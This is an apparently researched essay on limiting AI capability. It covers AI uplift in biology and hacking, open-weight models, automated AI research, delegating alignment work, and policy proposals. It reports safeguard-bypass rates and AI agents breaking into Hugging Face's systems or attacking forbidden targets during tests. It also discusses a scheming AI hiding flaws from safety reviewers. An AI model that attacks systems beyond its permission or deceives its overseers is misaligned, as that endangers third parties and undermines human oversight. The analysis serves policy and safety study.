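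| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast from the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people finished without AI and four with it, which is too few to rule out a real effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI users being a quarter as likely to finish as people without AI to being 2.6 times as likely. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about a third of the time.

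The AI group made more partial progress, getting further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

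In a trial without laboratory work, AI helped much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI alone often did better than novices using it. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

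The two trials used many of the same models, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks rather than the models. A novice can pass on a model's answer without understanding it, but can't grow cells just by repeating what a model says.

Neither trial covers the most worrying case, which is AI helping trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the practical skills. Nobody appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of how much AI helps them. The models in both trials are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

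AI companies have been more cautious than the laboratory result alone would suggest. In Anthropic's own small trials, AI noticeably improved novices' plans for acquiring biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. OpenAI also added protections in June 2025 as its models approached the "High" level of its biology rating, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These ratings are precautions and don't mean that anyone has used a model to make a weapon.

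### Viruses designed with AI

AI can also design viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues used models trained on genomes, much as chatbots are trained on text, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and doctors hope to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics.

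No published study has yet taken a new human virus from AI design to a successful laboratory test, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Genome models still have limitations, but the review finds that the gap between designing an organism and making one is narrowing, partly because automated laboratories can now build and test a model's designs and feed the results back to it. So far, these laboratories have done this mainly with proteins.

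### From a design to mass harm

To turn a design on a computer into a weapon, an attacker would still need materials and equipment, the skill to use them, a way to test the result, and a means of reaching many people. The laboratory trial covered only part of the skill requirement, because the researchers supplied a laboratory with all the equipment and materials.

Testing is a serious obstacle to developing any new biological weapon. Someone designing a disease would face the same uncertainty as a drug developer, but couldn't openly run trials. The effects of existing diseases are already known, so preventing an attack with one depends more on controlling materials and watching for people who try to obtain them.

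AI could raise the danger without making an attack easy. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of overcoming each of the four obstacles, and that the obstacles are independent. Its chance of overcoming all four is then one in 10,000. If AI makes one obstacle trivial, the chance rises to one in 1,000. If AI instead doubles the chance of overcoming each obstacle, the overall chance rises to one in 625. These numbers are invented, and real obstacles aren't independent, because a group that is good at overcoming one is probably good at overcoming others.

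That is still a small chance for any one group, but if a thousand groups tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from about 10% to about 80%. So modest help could matter a great deal if many people received it, but much less if very few people wanted to try.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Hackers face hardly any of these obstacles. They need only a computer and an internet connection, and they can test an attack on their own copy of the target's software. Each test clearly succeeds or fails, so an AI can learn from thousands of attempts, much as it does with a proof checker in mathematics. Progress has been correspondingly fast. OpenAI's models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

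On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, the model it was preparing for release. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's rating system, and the company had rated its earlier models one level lower. A model reaches the critical level if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a goal.

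OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1 after more tests, concluded that the model does meet the critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. When OpenAI tested it on 20 serious flaws that had recently become public, Astra also found and used two that nobody had reported.

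OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests written to get around its rules, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If each such request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI's other protections against this include filters outside the model and stricter rules for suspicious accounts.

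An AI can also attack without a malicious user. Some OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not among them, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. OpenAI then built a test that gave models a similar opportunity to attack forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

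### How long a head start lasts

A developer can refuse requests and close accounts only while it controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it privately, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave trusted security teams early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI able to build sophisticated attacks entirely by itself. The teams found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Within five months, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests but failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US government's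 testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Two independent groups have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models more systematically. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

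Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its open-weight model's training to make the model less dangerous before release. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the material solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version 81%, and the company's previous model 33.3%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model.

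Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains why the effect was so small. Moonshot hadn't set out to teach the model to hack. Much of its hacking ability came from the general data and training that also made it good at programming, and Moonshot kept the ordinary coding tasks. When AISI then tested the released model on practice networks, the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

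Moonshot argues that its model still trails the best closed ones. It also says that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that security experts rarely examine. Both points are reasonable, but attackers can also use the model to check that software.

### Patches and vaccines

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies have concluded that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious people, and he agrees. By October, so many serious flaws had been found that people spoke of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks this is partly because defenders are working harder to find and repair flaws, though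 the work has strained emergency responders.

Defenders have one important advantage, which is that a repaired flaw can't be used again. Suppose a program contains 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. If defenders have already fixed 90, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten is

1 − (1 − 0.1)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

If they have fixed 99, it is 10%. Repairs therefore help surprisingly little until they are nearly complete, and then they help a lot. In practice, the odds are probably better for defenders who start first with similar AI, because they will tend to find the same flaws attackers would.

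But a fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its fixes some time before it sends them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the AI model GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these fixes to attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. It succeeded against six recent releases for about $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026). Mozilla could send out its fixes sooner, but would have less time to check that they don't break anything. Old hospital equipment and factory controls are harder to protect, because their owners may update them rarely or never.

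Vaccines take much longer than software patches. A company can copy a patch to millions of computers in hours, but a vaccine has to go through human trials, and then factories have to make every dose and nurses have to inject it. Even the Covid vaccines took about a year.

Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every week. There would be about 800,000 cases after three months, and the total would approach the world's population after six. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but the example shows how much harm a delay can do. AI might design a vaccine in days, and robot factories might produce it quickly, but the trials would still take time.

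Some biological defences work even when the disease is unknown. Governments can stockpile good masks, clean the air in public buildings and monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses. AI could make such measures cheaper and better, but most of them need money and preparation more than intelligence.

AI currently helps attackers most in computing, where defenders can also respond fastest. It seems to help attackers less in biology, but defenders there are much slower. If AI and laboratory robots removed the need for practical skill, biology would become the more dangerous of the two, because attackers could develop weapons faster than vaccines could be tested.

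### Where a limit would have to lie

A ban on superintelligence would not remove these dangers. Astra reached OpenAI's critical level for hacking without being a superintelligence. A limit set at TED-AI would permit considerably more dangerous AI, at least as good as the top virologists and hackers and running in huge numbers.

Such a limit might also end the defenders' head start. If the best closed models stopped improving while open-weight developers kept their present pace, the open models would catch up in about six months, and attackers would then have AI as good as anyone's. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict open-weight releases too, or defenders would have to finish most of their repairs before the gap closed.

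Setting the limit low enough to remove the dangers would sacrifice many of AI's benefits. The models that made novices better than experts at virology questions date from the first half of 2025. Forbidding anything as capable would rule out the AI agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof and the checking of the 15,000-page classification, and much of the help that general models could give drug developers. Useful and dangerous abilities overlap especially closely in biology. OpenAI has tested whether AI can improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA, used in all sorts of ordinary research. An AI good at this would help vaccine developers as well as anyone trying to misuse biology.

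Even a very low limit would not affect the models people have already downloaded. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep working on private computers, and only better software and controls on biological materials would protect people from their misuse. Developers could still remove dangerous knowledge from future models without limiting their general intelligence. Moonshot's experience suggests this is difficult for hacking, which builds on ordinary programming skill. It may be easier for the rarer parts of virology, which most useful work doesn't require.

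## Better AI, and methods for making it safe

The skills that make AI good at hacking also make it good at AI research, which consists largely of writing programs and running experiments on computers. People could therefore use AI below a capability limit to build the AI that the limit forbids. They could also use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe, which is what many supporters of a delay want time to do.

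### The feedback loop

An AI company has its current model look for better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. The company trains a new model with them. The new model does research better or costs less to run, so the company can use better or more AI researchers in the next round. If each round goes faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI doing AI research.

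More researchers won't necessarily make the next improvement sooner, because it may be harder to find. Suppose better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the first such doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.6 times as much work as the last, the larger workforce finishes the second in 0.8 years, and later doublings come faster still. If each needs 2.4 times as much, the second takes 1.2 years, and the loop gradually slows down.

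The need for experiments can also slow the loop. Researchers test a new algorithm by training models with it, and if twice as many researchers share the same chips, each can run only half as many experiments. Doubling the workforce might then raise useful research by only 50%. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take under these invented figures.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Useful research after doubling the workforce | Time for ten doublings |
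|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.6 times | 2 times | 4.5 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | 10 years |
| 1.6 times | 1.5 times | 14 years |
| 2.4 times | 2 times | 26 years |

A small difference in either factor can determine whether progress explodes or slows down. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence "still could go either way". He adds that some algorithms may work only in larger models, so a company that couldn't enlarge its training runs might miss them. Even if the loop never accelerates, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

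### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine confidential data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

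Davidson points out that this rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra researchers would achieve little unless computing power also grew faster. Computing power could still run short later, when AI does more of the thinking and every idea has to wait until chips are free to test it.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

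Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by September, OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures, and that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It describes its agents as an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

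AI agents are unreliable at research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's November data that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The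 best public models reach a time horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, or around September 2028. At the old pace, it would take until mid-2030.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

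Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Part of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easy to achieve, but this can't explain the recent speed-up, because the best models passed thirty minutes long ago.

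It is much less clear how a horizon relates to real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolates from benchmark scores to estimate the length of task each model completes 80% of the time, then compares these estimates with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own agents at work. The estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI's agents and 41 times too long for Google's. By his figures, the actual 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents is only about 12 minutes.

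These figures conflict less than they seem to. METR's 27-hour horizon is for a 50% success rate, and OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own research. At that reliability the gap is about tenfold, and some of the remaining difference comes from requiring more reliable work. But reliability matters a great deal to the feedback loop, because an agent that works alone for weeks will carry its early mistakes into all its later work.

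### Forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on its team, gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, the level at which Plan A would pause, arrives before 2028.

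Their main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they keep only the runs of their model that match the new figure, the median date is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, mostly without assuming that AI speeds up research any further.

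The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the same few measurements from Anthropic. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had also said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they no longer wanted to rely on time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers.

The group's record on predicting the pace of AI progress is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%. Yet they now calculate that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true because the first covers a range of measures and the second covers only the speed-up from AI. However, the second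 depends heavily on evidence that the public can't see.

### Doubts about superintelligence

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects this expectation. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks it will require many key innovations, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He also dismisses the idea that the models will find these innovations themselves, calling it a "warmed-over version" of a notion futurists have promoted since the 1960s.

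Newport is right that nobody has a design for superintelligence, but the age of the idea is not evidence against it. Companies are also improving their algorithms, not just enlarging their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. The data from METR and OpenAI also provide some of the technical detail that Newport says is missing from talk of self-improvement, although METR's data came out two months after his essay.

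Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on world events underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders were too optimistic, but what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. This is evidence against dismissing the companies' forecasts as mere advertising. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of superintelligence, which haven't yet been tested.

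Newport's doubt about missing ideas is better supported. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, all three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on them. The loop might keep speeding up programming while people still supply most of the new ideas. AI research would then go several times faster without an intelligence explosion.

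### Computing power as a brake

A freeze on larger training runs would not stop the loop. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The computing power needed to reach a given ability also falls by a factor of three to six each year, according to estimates that Genewein and colleagues collect. At the faster rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take less than 0.5% as many in three years.

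Most of these gains have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. That makes them easier for large numbers of AI researchers to continue, because no single change depends on a brilliant idea. But testing each change takes computing power, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Larsen and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much this matters. With ten times less computing power for research, an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. One that would have taken a year would take six. If the relation is a power law, then

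speed ∝ (computing power)<sup>0.78</sup>

Halving the computing power would then make the explosion 1.7 times slower, and cutting it to a hundredth would make it 36 times slower. Larsen says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now.

Davidson has criticised Plan A for letting a large stock of chips, which he calls "dry tinder", build up for ordinary use. If the agreement collapsed, companies could switch those chips to research. If computing power kept growing 3.75-fold a year, as it has recently, it would rise tenfold in 21 months. By the same estimate, an explosion that began then would go about six times as fast as one that began now. A limit that held for only two years might therefore leave people less time to react than no limit at all, unless they had used those two years well.

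Automated research is one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Developers could also scale up a human-level system, find a fundamentally different kind of AI, or combine many agents into a group that outperforms any of them. The routes can reinforce each other. For instance, automated research might find the new kind of AI, possibly without a large training run.

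All four could run into obstacles. Good training data might run out, though models can generate some by practising in simulations. Each equal step in ability might need exponentially more computing power, in which case even very fast growth in chips and algorithms would bring only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues expect any accelerating growth to level off eventually, as it does in other finite systems. Nobody knows where it would level off, and a limit far above human ability would not prevent superintelligence.

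If AI were limited to the level of TED-AI, people would still have millions of expert AI workers who could help them break the limit. The limit would therefore have to cover what the workers do as well as how capable they are.

### Having AI do the safety research

Those same workers could study alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and gives this as one reason to build it. The AI Futures Project, however, thinks the companies have no adequate plan for controlling superintelligence because they have persuaded themselves that they can work out how to do it as they go.

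The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the case for delegating alignment research to AI in a 2025 essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* People would first need an AI that is about as good at alignment research as the best humans and safe enough to use for that purpose. It could then do far more research on its successors than people could. Building such an AI safely should be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, since people can test and contain an expert-level system more easily than one that outthinks them.

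If companies are racing and the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence takes a year, the AI researchers have at most a year to work on safety, and the companies also want them to make the next model better. Larsen estimates that the step would take about six years if developers moved nine-tenths of their research computing power from improving AI to making it safe. Over those six years, safety research would receive as much computing power as the entire research effort would otherwise use in 5.4 years. A complete pause at expert level would give safety research more.

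This helps only if the AI produces good research and people can tell that it has. Some alignment work is easy enough to check. For example, researchers can plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether a new method finds it. Carlsmith considers conceptual work harder to check. One conceptual question is whether an AI that behaved well in every test would still behave well once it had a real chance to take power. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so people have to judge the arguments without anything like a proof checker to help them.

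Current models are poor at this kind of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a form of safety research, and its staff scored the results and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A TED-AI would by definition match the top experts at both tasks. But developers might reach that level in AI research well before they reach it in alignment, because they have better ways to score AI research while training a model.

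Even if the work were excellent, there would be too much of it for people to read. A million AI researchers who each wrote one paper a month would produce a million papers a month. A thousand human experts, each reading one paper every working day, would get through about 20,000 of them, or 2%. AI could summarise and check the rest, but people would then be relying on AI to review its own research.

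The AIs doing the research might also be untrustworthy. A model with aims of its own could hide flaws in a safety method, or steer its successor towards the same aims. The simplest check is to give the model work that contains known mistakes. If an honest model reports 95 out of 100, it probably misses about 5% of similar mistakes. But a dishonest model could report all 100 and still hide another mistake that serves its aims.

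People could respond to this in several ways. They could have the AI start with the work that is easiest to check, such as building tools for reading what goes on inside a model, and use those tools to examine the AI before trusting it with conceptual questions. They could also have models from different developers review each other, or use older, weaker models that they have better reason to trust as reviewers. None of these checks is foolproof. Models trained on similar data may share the same faults, and a weaker model may miss what a stronger one hides. But the AI under inspection would be no more than expert-level, and to avoid being caught it would have to get past every check for as long as the research lasted.

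Delegation therefore looks more promising under a limit than in a race, because people would have years to repeat experiments and throw out results they couldn't understand. But it is still far from a worked-out method. The AI Futures Project lists Plan A's alignment roadmap as a supplement, under "Speculative Analysis".

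## Where proposals draw the line, and what each would leave available

Proposals to limit AI range from outlawing systems that companies already sell to permitting anything short of superintelligence. A proposal's name is a poor guide to what it would prohibit, because a ban on "superintelligence" can cover far weaker AI, depending on how its drafters define the term.

### A bill that would reach today's models

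Read literally, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets the lowest limit of these proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts an AI as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. An AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The first test is closer to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI than to superintelligence.

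The bill would also ban any AI with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess or fund an AI with any of the six traits, or use it even inside a company.

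The bill's sponsors said when they announced it that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason, which is critical of the bill, concludes that it would outlaw what the leading companies now develop. That conclusion is hard to avoid, since OpenAI itself rates Astra at its critical level for hacking. The ban on possession also seems to cover anyone who keeps a copy of a capable open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

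Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". A separate pause on advanced AI development would last until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. The bill would probably still allow AlphaFold, because predicting protein shapes involves none of the five traits above, but probably not a general model that can write programs, read papers and plan experiments. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. Such a bill could let mathematicians and drug companies use Astra while forbidding OpenAI to use it to build a successor.

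### Freezing AI near its present level

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable but keep current, safe applications in use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe in time. The halt would last until developers were on track, potentially for decades.

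The treaty would limit the number of operations, or calculations, used to train a model. It would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it.

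To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check what people use them for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these widely used chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

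Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow the fall in the price of using the AI that remained. If only chips improved, at the past decade's rate of 1.5-fold a year, the $6.5 million Navier–Stokes search would cost about $113,000 in ten years, compared with about six dollars if algorithms improved too.

The treaty would have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They concede that the treaty would give up beneficial AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, and companies have since come much closer to that point.

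Plan S, one of four alternatives that the AI Futures Project contrasts with Plan A, is an indefinite halt. Which AI would remain available depends on when the halt starts. A halt today would leave people with models like Astra and Fable 5.2. A halt in 2029, the year of the international deal in Plan A, might leave them with AI at the level of top experts, if the project's latest forecasts are right. Some supporters would end the halt only when enhanced people or brain emulations could take over the work.

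### Tools, but no autonomous experts

Aguirre would allow AI to keep improving as long as no system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he places this combination behind "Gates" that must stay closed. Systems with only one of the three properties worry him least. Those with two would be legal but would need "major efforts to manage". He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because anyone who can modify a model can probably remove its safeguards.

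People would have to make the important decisions themselves. Where a system acted alone, its developer would have to state the probability of something going wrong and justify the figure, as engineers already do for other dangerous machines. Aguirre hopes that developers could eventually prove mathematically that a person can always shut a system down. Developers can now prove only simple properties of short programs, though this year's results in mathematics suggest that AI could soon help with longer programs.

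Aguirre thinks people would "lose surprisingly little", because scientists with good tools could do most of what autonomous AI would do. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". His claim is strongest in medicine, where trials take most of the time whoever designs the drug, and weakest in heavy industry, where factories without human workers would need autonomous AI. In mathematics, his proposal would allow AlphaEvolve but probably not 10,000 general-purpose agents working unattended for 88 hours.

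### Experts, but nothing smarter

Plan A sets a higher limit. Under a 2029 deal between the United States and China, developers may improve AI slowly until it matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then they stop until 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. An international consortium decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use.

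This limit would permit almost everything in the earlier cases that does not depend on superhuman insight, including an economy that doubles in about a year. It would also permit AIs that can hack or do virology at an expert level, so the consortium would need separate rules for what those AIs may do.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, would forbid only superintelligence. It calls for the ban to stay until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly backs the project. A draft U.S. Senate bill (2026) that would halt construction of new AI data centres quotes this demand. The statement sets no numerical threshold, so it leaves open whether a million expert-level AIs working together would be legal.

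Dario Amodei's policy for Anthropic slows AI development without capping capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. At the pace METR measured, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. His policy would eventually leave every technology available, including any that only superintelligence could invent, but it would give people little extra time unless the delays became much longer.

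### The limits compared

| Proposal | What it would stop | How people would check | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI at human level across many tasks, or with any precursor trait | Tests, review of plans, approval before release | Development pause ends once rules exist; the ban has no stated end |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | When superintelligence can be safe, perhaps after decades |
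| Plan S | Further advances in AI | Would need controls much like the treaty's | Indefinite |
| Aguirre's gates | High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system | Limits on computing power, evidence of human control | When developers can guarantee safety |
| Plan A | AI above top-expert level | Public research, monitored chips | 2040 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
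| Amodei's pacing | Nothing permanently | Anthropic's own decisions | No fixed date |

The next table applies the estimates from the seven cases to four of these levels. The statement and Amodei's policy would allow at least as much as the last column shows. The entries assume that governments enforce each limit and add no other rules.

| Case | The bill, read literally | Today's AI, frozen | Tools only | Top-expert AI |
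|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Narrow programs | More results like those of 2026 | Rapid progress under human direction | Nearly everything that thinking and checking can reach |
| Medicine | Protein prediction and molecule design | Faster drug discovery | Better molecules and perhaps better targets | Much faster biology, with trials still slow |
| Energy and industry | Ordinary automation | Some further automation | Higher output per worker | Output doubling about yearly |
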